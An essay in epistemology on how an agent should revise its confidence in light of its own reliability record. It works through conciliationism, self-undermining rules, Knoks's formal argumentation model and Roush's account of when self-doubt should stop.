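An agent that lowers its confidence because of its own report is following a rule. In the running case, the rule is that if 30 in 100 answers of some kind are wrong, the agent should be 70 per cent confident in each. The agent had to reason its way to this rule, and many philosophers reject it. If the report covers the agent's conclusions about rules as well as its answers about geography, the agent should apparently apply the rule to itself.

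### The loop

Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that the discounting rule is correct, and accepts a conclusion only when it is at least 90 per cent sure of it. Applying the rule lowers its confidence in the rule to 70 per cent, so it stops accepting and using the rule. But without the rule, the agent no longer treats its report as a reason to doubt its conclusions, and its original case for the rule is as strong as before. So it accepts the rule again, and the cycle repeats.

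Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* describes a similar loop in degrees of confidence. Connie becomes 99 per cent confident of conciliationism, the view that one should become less confident when an equally able and informed person disagrees. Steadman, whom she considers her equal in philosophy, is just as confident that one may stick to one's view. Following conciliationism, she drops to about 50 per cent. But she now thinks there is an even chance that Steadman's view is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99. If she averages the two recommendations, weighting each by how likely she thinks the rule behind it is to be correct, she moves up to about 75 per cent. Conciliationism now seems more likely to her than Steadman's view, so the weights change. She recalculates and gets about 62 per cent, which changes the weights again.

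Matt Weiner pointed out that these adjustments can converge. If Connie started certain of conciliationism and Steadman certain of his view, her stable confidence c would satisfy c = 0.5c + 1(1 − c), which gives two-thirds. In the running case, the agent chooses between discounting to 70 per cent and staying at 90, so c = 0.7c + 0.9(1 − c), which gives 75 per cent. Its successive figures of 70, 76, 74.8 and 75.04 per cent approach that value quickly.

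Christensen finds something incoherent in this averaging even when it settles on a stable level of confidence. The more confident Connie is in conciliationism, the more weight she gives its recommendation to be less confident in it. He also notes that conciliationism alone requires her to lower her confidence only once, after talking to Steadman. The loop starts when she also assumes that she should follow a rule less closely as she loses confidence in it.

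### Inconsistent instructions and lost support

Critics object that a rule of this kind gives inconsistent instructions, and also that it destroys the justification for believing it. In *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*, Knoks considers these two objections the most pressing of four related worries. The other two are that a conciliationist must give up her view if a stubborn opponent keeps disagreeing with it, and that she can't hold any stable view of disagreement.

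Elga gave the best-known argument for inconsistency, which *Epistemic Modesty Defended* quotes. Suppose method M recommends one state of belief to someone who has seen lightning and then a rainbow, method N recommends another, and nobody can be in both states at once. Suppose M also recommends switching to N on seeing lightning. Then anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow can't do everything M recommends. Likewise, the discounting rule requires the agent to be 70 per cent confident in "yes", but it also requires the agent to doubt the rule and so, it seems, to move back towards 90 per cent, which would break the rule. Universal agreement about the rule wouldn't help, because the rule would still give conflicting instructions in possible cases where someone had reason to doubt it.

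The charge of lost support is less serious. Because evidence is sometimes misleading, a claim can be true even though nobody can currently be justified in believing it. If all the experts accepted conciliationism, it would no longer tell its supporters to doubt it. In 2009, Christensen suggested that conciliationists could meanwhile keep arguing for the view and hope that opinion would change. He later decided that this was too relaxed, because it did not answer the charge of inconsistency. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that conciliationism undermines itself, and that people should abandon any view that is almost certainly hopeless. The agent in the running case, however, is no longer certain of the discounting rule but still thinks it more likely right than wrong, so it has not lost all hope for the rule.

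According to *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, if self-undermining refuted conciliationism, it would also refute a wide range of views on which people should take evidence of their own mistakes seriously. This does not answer either charge, but it makes both harder to accept, because an agent that rejected every rule of this kind would have no reason to change its mind on learning that it was drunk.

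### Exempting the rule

Elga's own solution was to restrict the rule. *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) recommends conciliation on every topic except disagreement itself. Connie would then compromise with other philosophers about free will but not with Steadman about conciliationism, so the loop could not start.

Elga had an argument for this, though it looks like special pleading. Drawing on work by David Lewis and Hartry Field, he argued that people's most basic methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. Knoks (2023) explains in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* that Elga drew an analogy with a consumer magazine that recommends buying only toaster X and also recommends following a second magazine, which favours toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. A magazine that rates its rivals can avoid the problem only by never rating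 any of them above itself, and Elga thinks the same is true of any basic method.

In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) doubts that the exemption fits the reasons for having the rule. He imagines Twyla, who follows a restricted rule like Elga's. She is only moderately confident of her solution to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, because she knows that experts disagree about it, but she is fully confident of her restricted rule, however many experts reject it. She arrived at both views by the same sort of philosophical thinking, so if she is unreliable about one, it is hard to see why she should be reliable about the other.

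The running case has the same difficulty. An agent that exempted the rule would be 90 per cent sure of the rule and 70 per cent sure of everything else it worked out in the same way. If 30 in 100 of its conclusions about rules are wrong, the need for consistency doesn't make this one more likely to be right. The exemption is harmless only if the agent has separate grounds for it, such as a good record in reasoning about probability when its poor record is in geography.

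Lewis's argument also does not fully support the exemption. Christensen points out that Lewis required a method to be at least as accurate as its rivals by its own estimates, but did not require its user to be confident that it is the rational method. An agent that expects a confidence of 70 per cent to be more accurate than 90 can meet Lewis's condition while doubting that rationality requires discounting.

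Knoks reports two other defenses of continued belief in the rule. Tomas Bogardus holds that people have a special rational insight into the truth of conciliationism, which protects it from disagreement. John Pittard argues that a conciliationist who faces disagreement about conciliationism can't defer to her opponent both in what she believes and in how she reasons, so she may reasonably keep her view. Neither defense helps much in the running case, because an agent that doubts its own reasoning has as much reason to doubt its insights, and it has no opponent to defer to.

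### Following a rule without believing it

The loop arises only if the agent stops following the rule when it stops believing it. Several philosophers deny that the two must go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals by Sanford Goldberg, Zach Barnett and Will Fleisher on which a person takes some attitude other than belief toward such a principle. The person may then be able to keep that attitude despite doubts that rule out belief.

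Christensen answers that the rule applies to people whether or not they believe it. If the discounting rule is correct, the agent should be 70 per cent confident in "yes" even when it has good reason to doubt the rule. Elga thought that one should always follow the rule and believe that one should, whereas Christensen thinks one should always follow it, whatever one ought to believe about it. The rule's instructions are then consistent, because an agent can be 70 per cent confident both in "yes" and in the rule. The drawback is some epistemic akrasia, since the agent will sometimes hold beliefs that it thinks may be irrational.

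Christensen tries to make this drawback seem acceptable with the example of Modini, a philosophy student. She is 95 per cent confident of her answer to Newcomb's problem until she learns that only a little over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree with it, and her confidence then drops to 75 per cent. Later, some senior students whom she considers better philosophers tell her that a rational person relies on her own mind and ignores evidence that she is fallible. She decides that they are probably right. But she does so by deferring to them, which is irrational on their theory, and she goes on deferring to experts about other questions. When one of the students points this out, she replies that ignoring her fallibility would give her inaccurate beliefs, and that she would rather be right than rational.

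Modini's answer makes sense because she is unsure what rationality requires but has a view about what makes beliefs accurate. The agent in the running case could give the same answer. If it accepts that 70 in 100 of its answers are right, it will expect a better Brier score at 70 per cent confidence than at 90, so it has a reason to discount, and that reason doesn't depend on any theory of rationality.

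Christensen nevertheless concludes that a defence of akrasia based on the agent's views about accuracy can't succeed in general, though he thinks akrasia can be rational without it. Such a defence seems weak in the running case if the agent doubts all its reasoning, because it used reasoning to work out which confidence would score better. It would then have no trusted estimate of accuracy to set against its doubts about the rule. For narrower doubts, though, Modini's reply seems good.

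According to Knoks, Jonathan Matheson thinks instead that someone with good enough evidence against conciliationism should give it up, and then no longer needs to follow its advice about other topics. This avoids akrasia, but it has a strange result in the running case. An agent that doubted only its answers would be 70 per cent confident in "yes". If it also came to doubt its views about rules, it could go back to 90 per cent, becoming surer of its answer because it found more of its thinking unreliable.

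### Exceptions, hierarchies and a rule for everything

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no system of rules can accommodate this kind of defeat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, her argument starts from the pilot's conflict between believing what her readings entail and taking account of her altitude.

One way to remove the conflict is to add an exception to the rule about entailment, so that people should believe what their evidence entails unless they have reason to think they have reasoned badly. But someone can also have reason to doubt the amended rule. A respected logician might tell the pilot, wrongly, that the exception is a mistake. If the pilot may then set the amended rule aside, the rule needs another exception for misleading logicians, and she can come to doubt that version too.

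A hierarchy of rules does not solve the problem either. Suppose a higher rule, that people should discount for unreliability, overrides the lower rule about entailment. The pilot may have reason to doubt the higher rule, and then a still higher rule must override that one. She also needs a rule for deciding which of the others applies to her situation, and she can doubt that rule too. Either the hierarchy never ends or it stops at a rule that doubt cannot defeat.

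The last possibility is a single rule that gives the correct response to every possible situation, including those in which people doubt their rules. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this the Über-rule. She objects that it would be too complicated for anyone to grasp and quite unlike the rules people think they follow. It would also leave us with a kind of particularism, on which each case has a right response but no informative general account explains why it is right. And if doubts can't defeat the Über-rule because it is always correct, she asks why they should defeat the simple rule that the pilot should believe what her readings entail. She concludes that we should reject higher-order defeat.

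Darren Bradley (2019) defends the Über-rule, while accepting particularism and allowing that the rule might be infinitely long. He argues that the rule applies to everyone but is still open to doubt, because a person may get misleading evidence against it and rationally lose some confidence in it. A rule may therefore give the right answer in every case without entitling anyone to be certain of it in every case, a distinction that Lasonen-Aarnio's last objection does not make. When someone has evidence against the Über-rule, the rule itself may prescribe being less confident in it.

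Bradley's distinction seems right, and it also answers the question about simpler rules. We can accept that some rule is always correct without accepting that it is the rule about entailment, because a pilot who tried her best to follow that rule would often crash. But the Über-rule can't guide an agent that doesn't know what the rule prescribes. The agent in the running case still needs a rule it can apply, such as matching its confidence to its record, and any rule that short will probably give the wrong answer in some cases.

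### Knoks's model

Knoks tests the charge of inconsistency by building a formal model of a conciliatory reasoner. Like Horty, he represents the reasoning with defaults, which are rules that allow exceptions. His main example is a person who has concluded, after careful thought, that free will exists and that conciliationism is correct. Her friend Milo, a metaphysician, disagrees about free will, and her friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, disagrees about conciliationism.

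Let L be the claim that free will exists and C the claim that conciliationism is correct. Seems(X) means that the person's best thinking about X led her to conclude X, and Disagree(X) means that she is in genuine disagreement about X with someone equally capable. Out(n) takes rule n out of use, and Reasonable(n) makes it available. With an arrow for "conclude by default", her rules are:

1. Seems(L) → L
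2. Seems(Disagree(L)) → Disagree(L)
3. Disagree(L) → Out(1)
4. Seems(C) → C
5. Seems(Disagree(C)) → Disagree(C)
6. Disagree(C) → Out(4)
7. C → Reasonable(3)
8. C → Reasonable(6)

Rules 1 and 4 let her trust her own thinking, and rules 2 and 5 let her accept that the disagreements are genuine. Rules 3 and 6, the conciliatory rules, require her to stop relying on her thinking about a disputed question. Rules 7 and 8 allow her to use the conciliatory rules only if she believes conciliationism. She can use all the other rules from the start.

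In default logic, a set of rules in force is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are available, whose premises hold, and that nothing contradicts or excludes. No set is acceptable here. If rule 4 is in force, she concludes C, which makes rule 6 available, and rule 6 excludes rule 4. If rule 4 is not in force, she can't conclude C, so rule 6 is unavailable and nothing excludes rule 4. A claim follows if every acceptable set supports it, so when there are no acceptable sets, every claim follows trivially, including contradictions.

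An earlier version of the model didn't require rules to be available and had no rules 7 and 8. In that version, she stops trusting her thinking about both questions, and the logic doesn't break down. So the model supports Christensen's diagnosis that the loop appears only if following the rule depends on believing it.

Knoks keeps rules 7 and 8 but changes the logic. He turns the defaults into a graph of arguments. A set of rules counts as an argument if the starting facts and the other rules in the set are enough to trigger each rule and make it available. One argument attacks another if the first's conclusions contradict or exclude a rule that the second uses. The table lists the most important arguments.

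| Argument | Rules used | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | Conciliationism is correct | none |
| A2 | 4, 5, 6, 8 | Rule 4 is out of use | A1, A2, A4 |
| A3 | 1 | Free will exists | none |
| A4 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | Rule 1 is out of use | A3 |
| A5 | 2 | The disagreement with Milo is genuine | none |
| A6 | 5 | The disagreement with Evelyn is genuine | none |

A2 attacks itself because it relies on rule 4 to show that rule 4 is out of use. Knoks applies Dung's preferred semantics, which accepts only A5 and A6 of the six arguments. The person should therefore believe neither conciliationism nor free will. This advice is consistent, so Elga was wrong to think that a conciliatory view must contradict itself in such cases. Grounded semantics gives the same result. The weak admissibility of Baumann and colleagues, which disregards self-attacking arguments, would accept A1 and A4 instead.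 The person would then keep her belief in conciliationism as if Evelyn had never spoken, much as Elga's exemption allows.

### Odd verdicts and degrees of confidence

The verdict of the preferred semantics still looks odd. If the person no longer believes conciliationism, it is unclear why she should back off from free will because Milo disagrees. Knoks thinks it looks odd because the story leaves out how confident she is of each conclusion. He therefore ranks the rules by strength and compares arguments by Pollock's weakest-link principle, so that a weaker argument can't defeat a stronger one. The results depend on four degrees of confidence:

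- She gives up conciliationism if she is at least as sure that the disagreement with Evelyn is genuine as she is of her reasoning for conciliationism.
- She gives up free will if she is at least as sure of two other things as she is of her reasoning about free will, namely that the disagreement with Milo is genuine and that her reasoning for conciliationism is right.

So she may sometimes keep both beliefs. Suppose she is surer of free will than of conciliationism, and surer of conciliationism than that Evelyn really disagrees with her. Knoks thinks it would be foolish for her to give up a view because of one she is less confident in. She may also keep her belief in free will if she suspects that she and Milo are using words differently. A referee objected that a view with these results is not really conciliatory. Knoks replied that she would still suspend judgement if she were sure enough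 that the disagreement was genuine.

Whether she keeps her belief in free will does not depend on whether she keeps her belief in conciliationism. To defend the case in which she gives up both, Knoks imagines how she might reason when she is surer of conciliationism than of free will. If conciliationism is correct, she should not trust her reasoning about free will, because Milo disagrees. If it is incorrect, then reasoning she trusted more has led her astray, and it is safer not to rely on reasoning she trusted less. Either way, she should not believe in free will. Knoks admits that this may seem overly cautious, and that it is slightly less intuitive when she is equally confident of everything.

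The weaker half of this argument is the one that supposes conciliationism is false. A mistake about one subject casts doubt on a less confidently held conclusion about another only if the two share a source of error. If someone was 95 per cent sure of a theory of disagreement and turned out to be wrong, she need not give up an arithmetic answer she was 90 per cent sure of. The argument is stronger in the running case, because the same faculty produced both the answer and the rule.

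The model has a more serious problem when the doubt comes from the agent's own report. Suppose we read Disagree(X) as "my report covers X". If the agent is 90 per cent sure of "yes" and only 80 per cent sure of the discounting rule, the attack on "yes" fails and "yes" keeps its full strength. But the agent's 90 per cent confidence may result from the unreliability it has reported, so greater overconfidence would give its answer more protection. Knoks avoids this by stipulating that the degrees of confidence are rational, meaning justified by the agent's situation, but an agent that knew its rational degrees of confidence would have little need of the model.

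Knoks's ranking, like Pollock's strengths, can't produce a discount to 70 per cent. He kept attacks all or nothing because he didn't know how to represent a partial loss of support formally. The model therefore shows that an agent can doubt its rule without contradiction, but not how far it should discount meanwhile.

The other Knoks paper applies a simpler version of the model to doubts about the evidence that triggers the rule. Thomas Mulligan had argued that conciliationism produces a paradox if someone disputes whether one's opponent is one's equal. The dispute is a reason to doubt one's ability to judge who is an equal, but one relied on that ability in taking the dispute seriously. An agent that doubts its own reliability report can face the same problem. Knoks treats it in the same way, by spelling out which conclusion depends on which.

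### When to stop second-guessing

An agent doesn't have to prove its rule before using it. If it did, it would need a further rule for assessing the proof, and Lasonen-Aarnio's hierarchy would begin again. It has to use some basic method of responding to evidence before checking that method, though it may have reason to check it later. An agent can use a method without being certain of it, so Elga was wrong to conclude that the agent must exempt its basic method from doubt.

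In *Second Guessing*, Roush offers her account of self-doubt partly as a principled way to know when to stop doubting oneself. Her rule calls for revision only when an agent has evidence that its confidence doesn't match its reliability. The mere thought that it might be wrong again is not enough, so Hume's regress of doubts need not eliminate belief.

Suppose the agent's record shows that when it feels 90 per cent sure, it is right 70 per cent of the time, and that when it feels 70 per cent sure, it is right 60 per cent of the time. It felt 90 per cent sure of "yes", so it lowers its confidence to 70. It should stop there rather than look up 70 in the record and go down to 60, because the figure of 60 comes from answers it felt 70 per cent sure of before any discounting. It would have reason to discount further if someone marked 100 of the answers it had already discounted to 70 per cent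 and found only 55 of them right.

We can treat doubts about the discounting rule in the same way. If the agent learns that many philosophers reject the rule, it has reason to be less sure that rationality requires discounting. But their disagreement is not evidence that answers like "yes" are right more or less than 70 per cent of the time, so the agent may stay at 70 per cent while the philosophical question remains open. It needn't move to the 75 per cent it would get by averaging the rules. By contrast, evidence that discounting had made the agent's past forecasts less accurate would bear directly on the 70 per cent figure.

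This way of stopping works only while the agent can still read a record and draw a conclusion from it. If the agent doubts that its past accuracy has any bearing on its next answer, neither a longer record nor another rule for using one will help. If it used its past mistakes to estimate that 30 in 100 of its answers are wrong, this doubt also removes its reason for believing that estimate.
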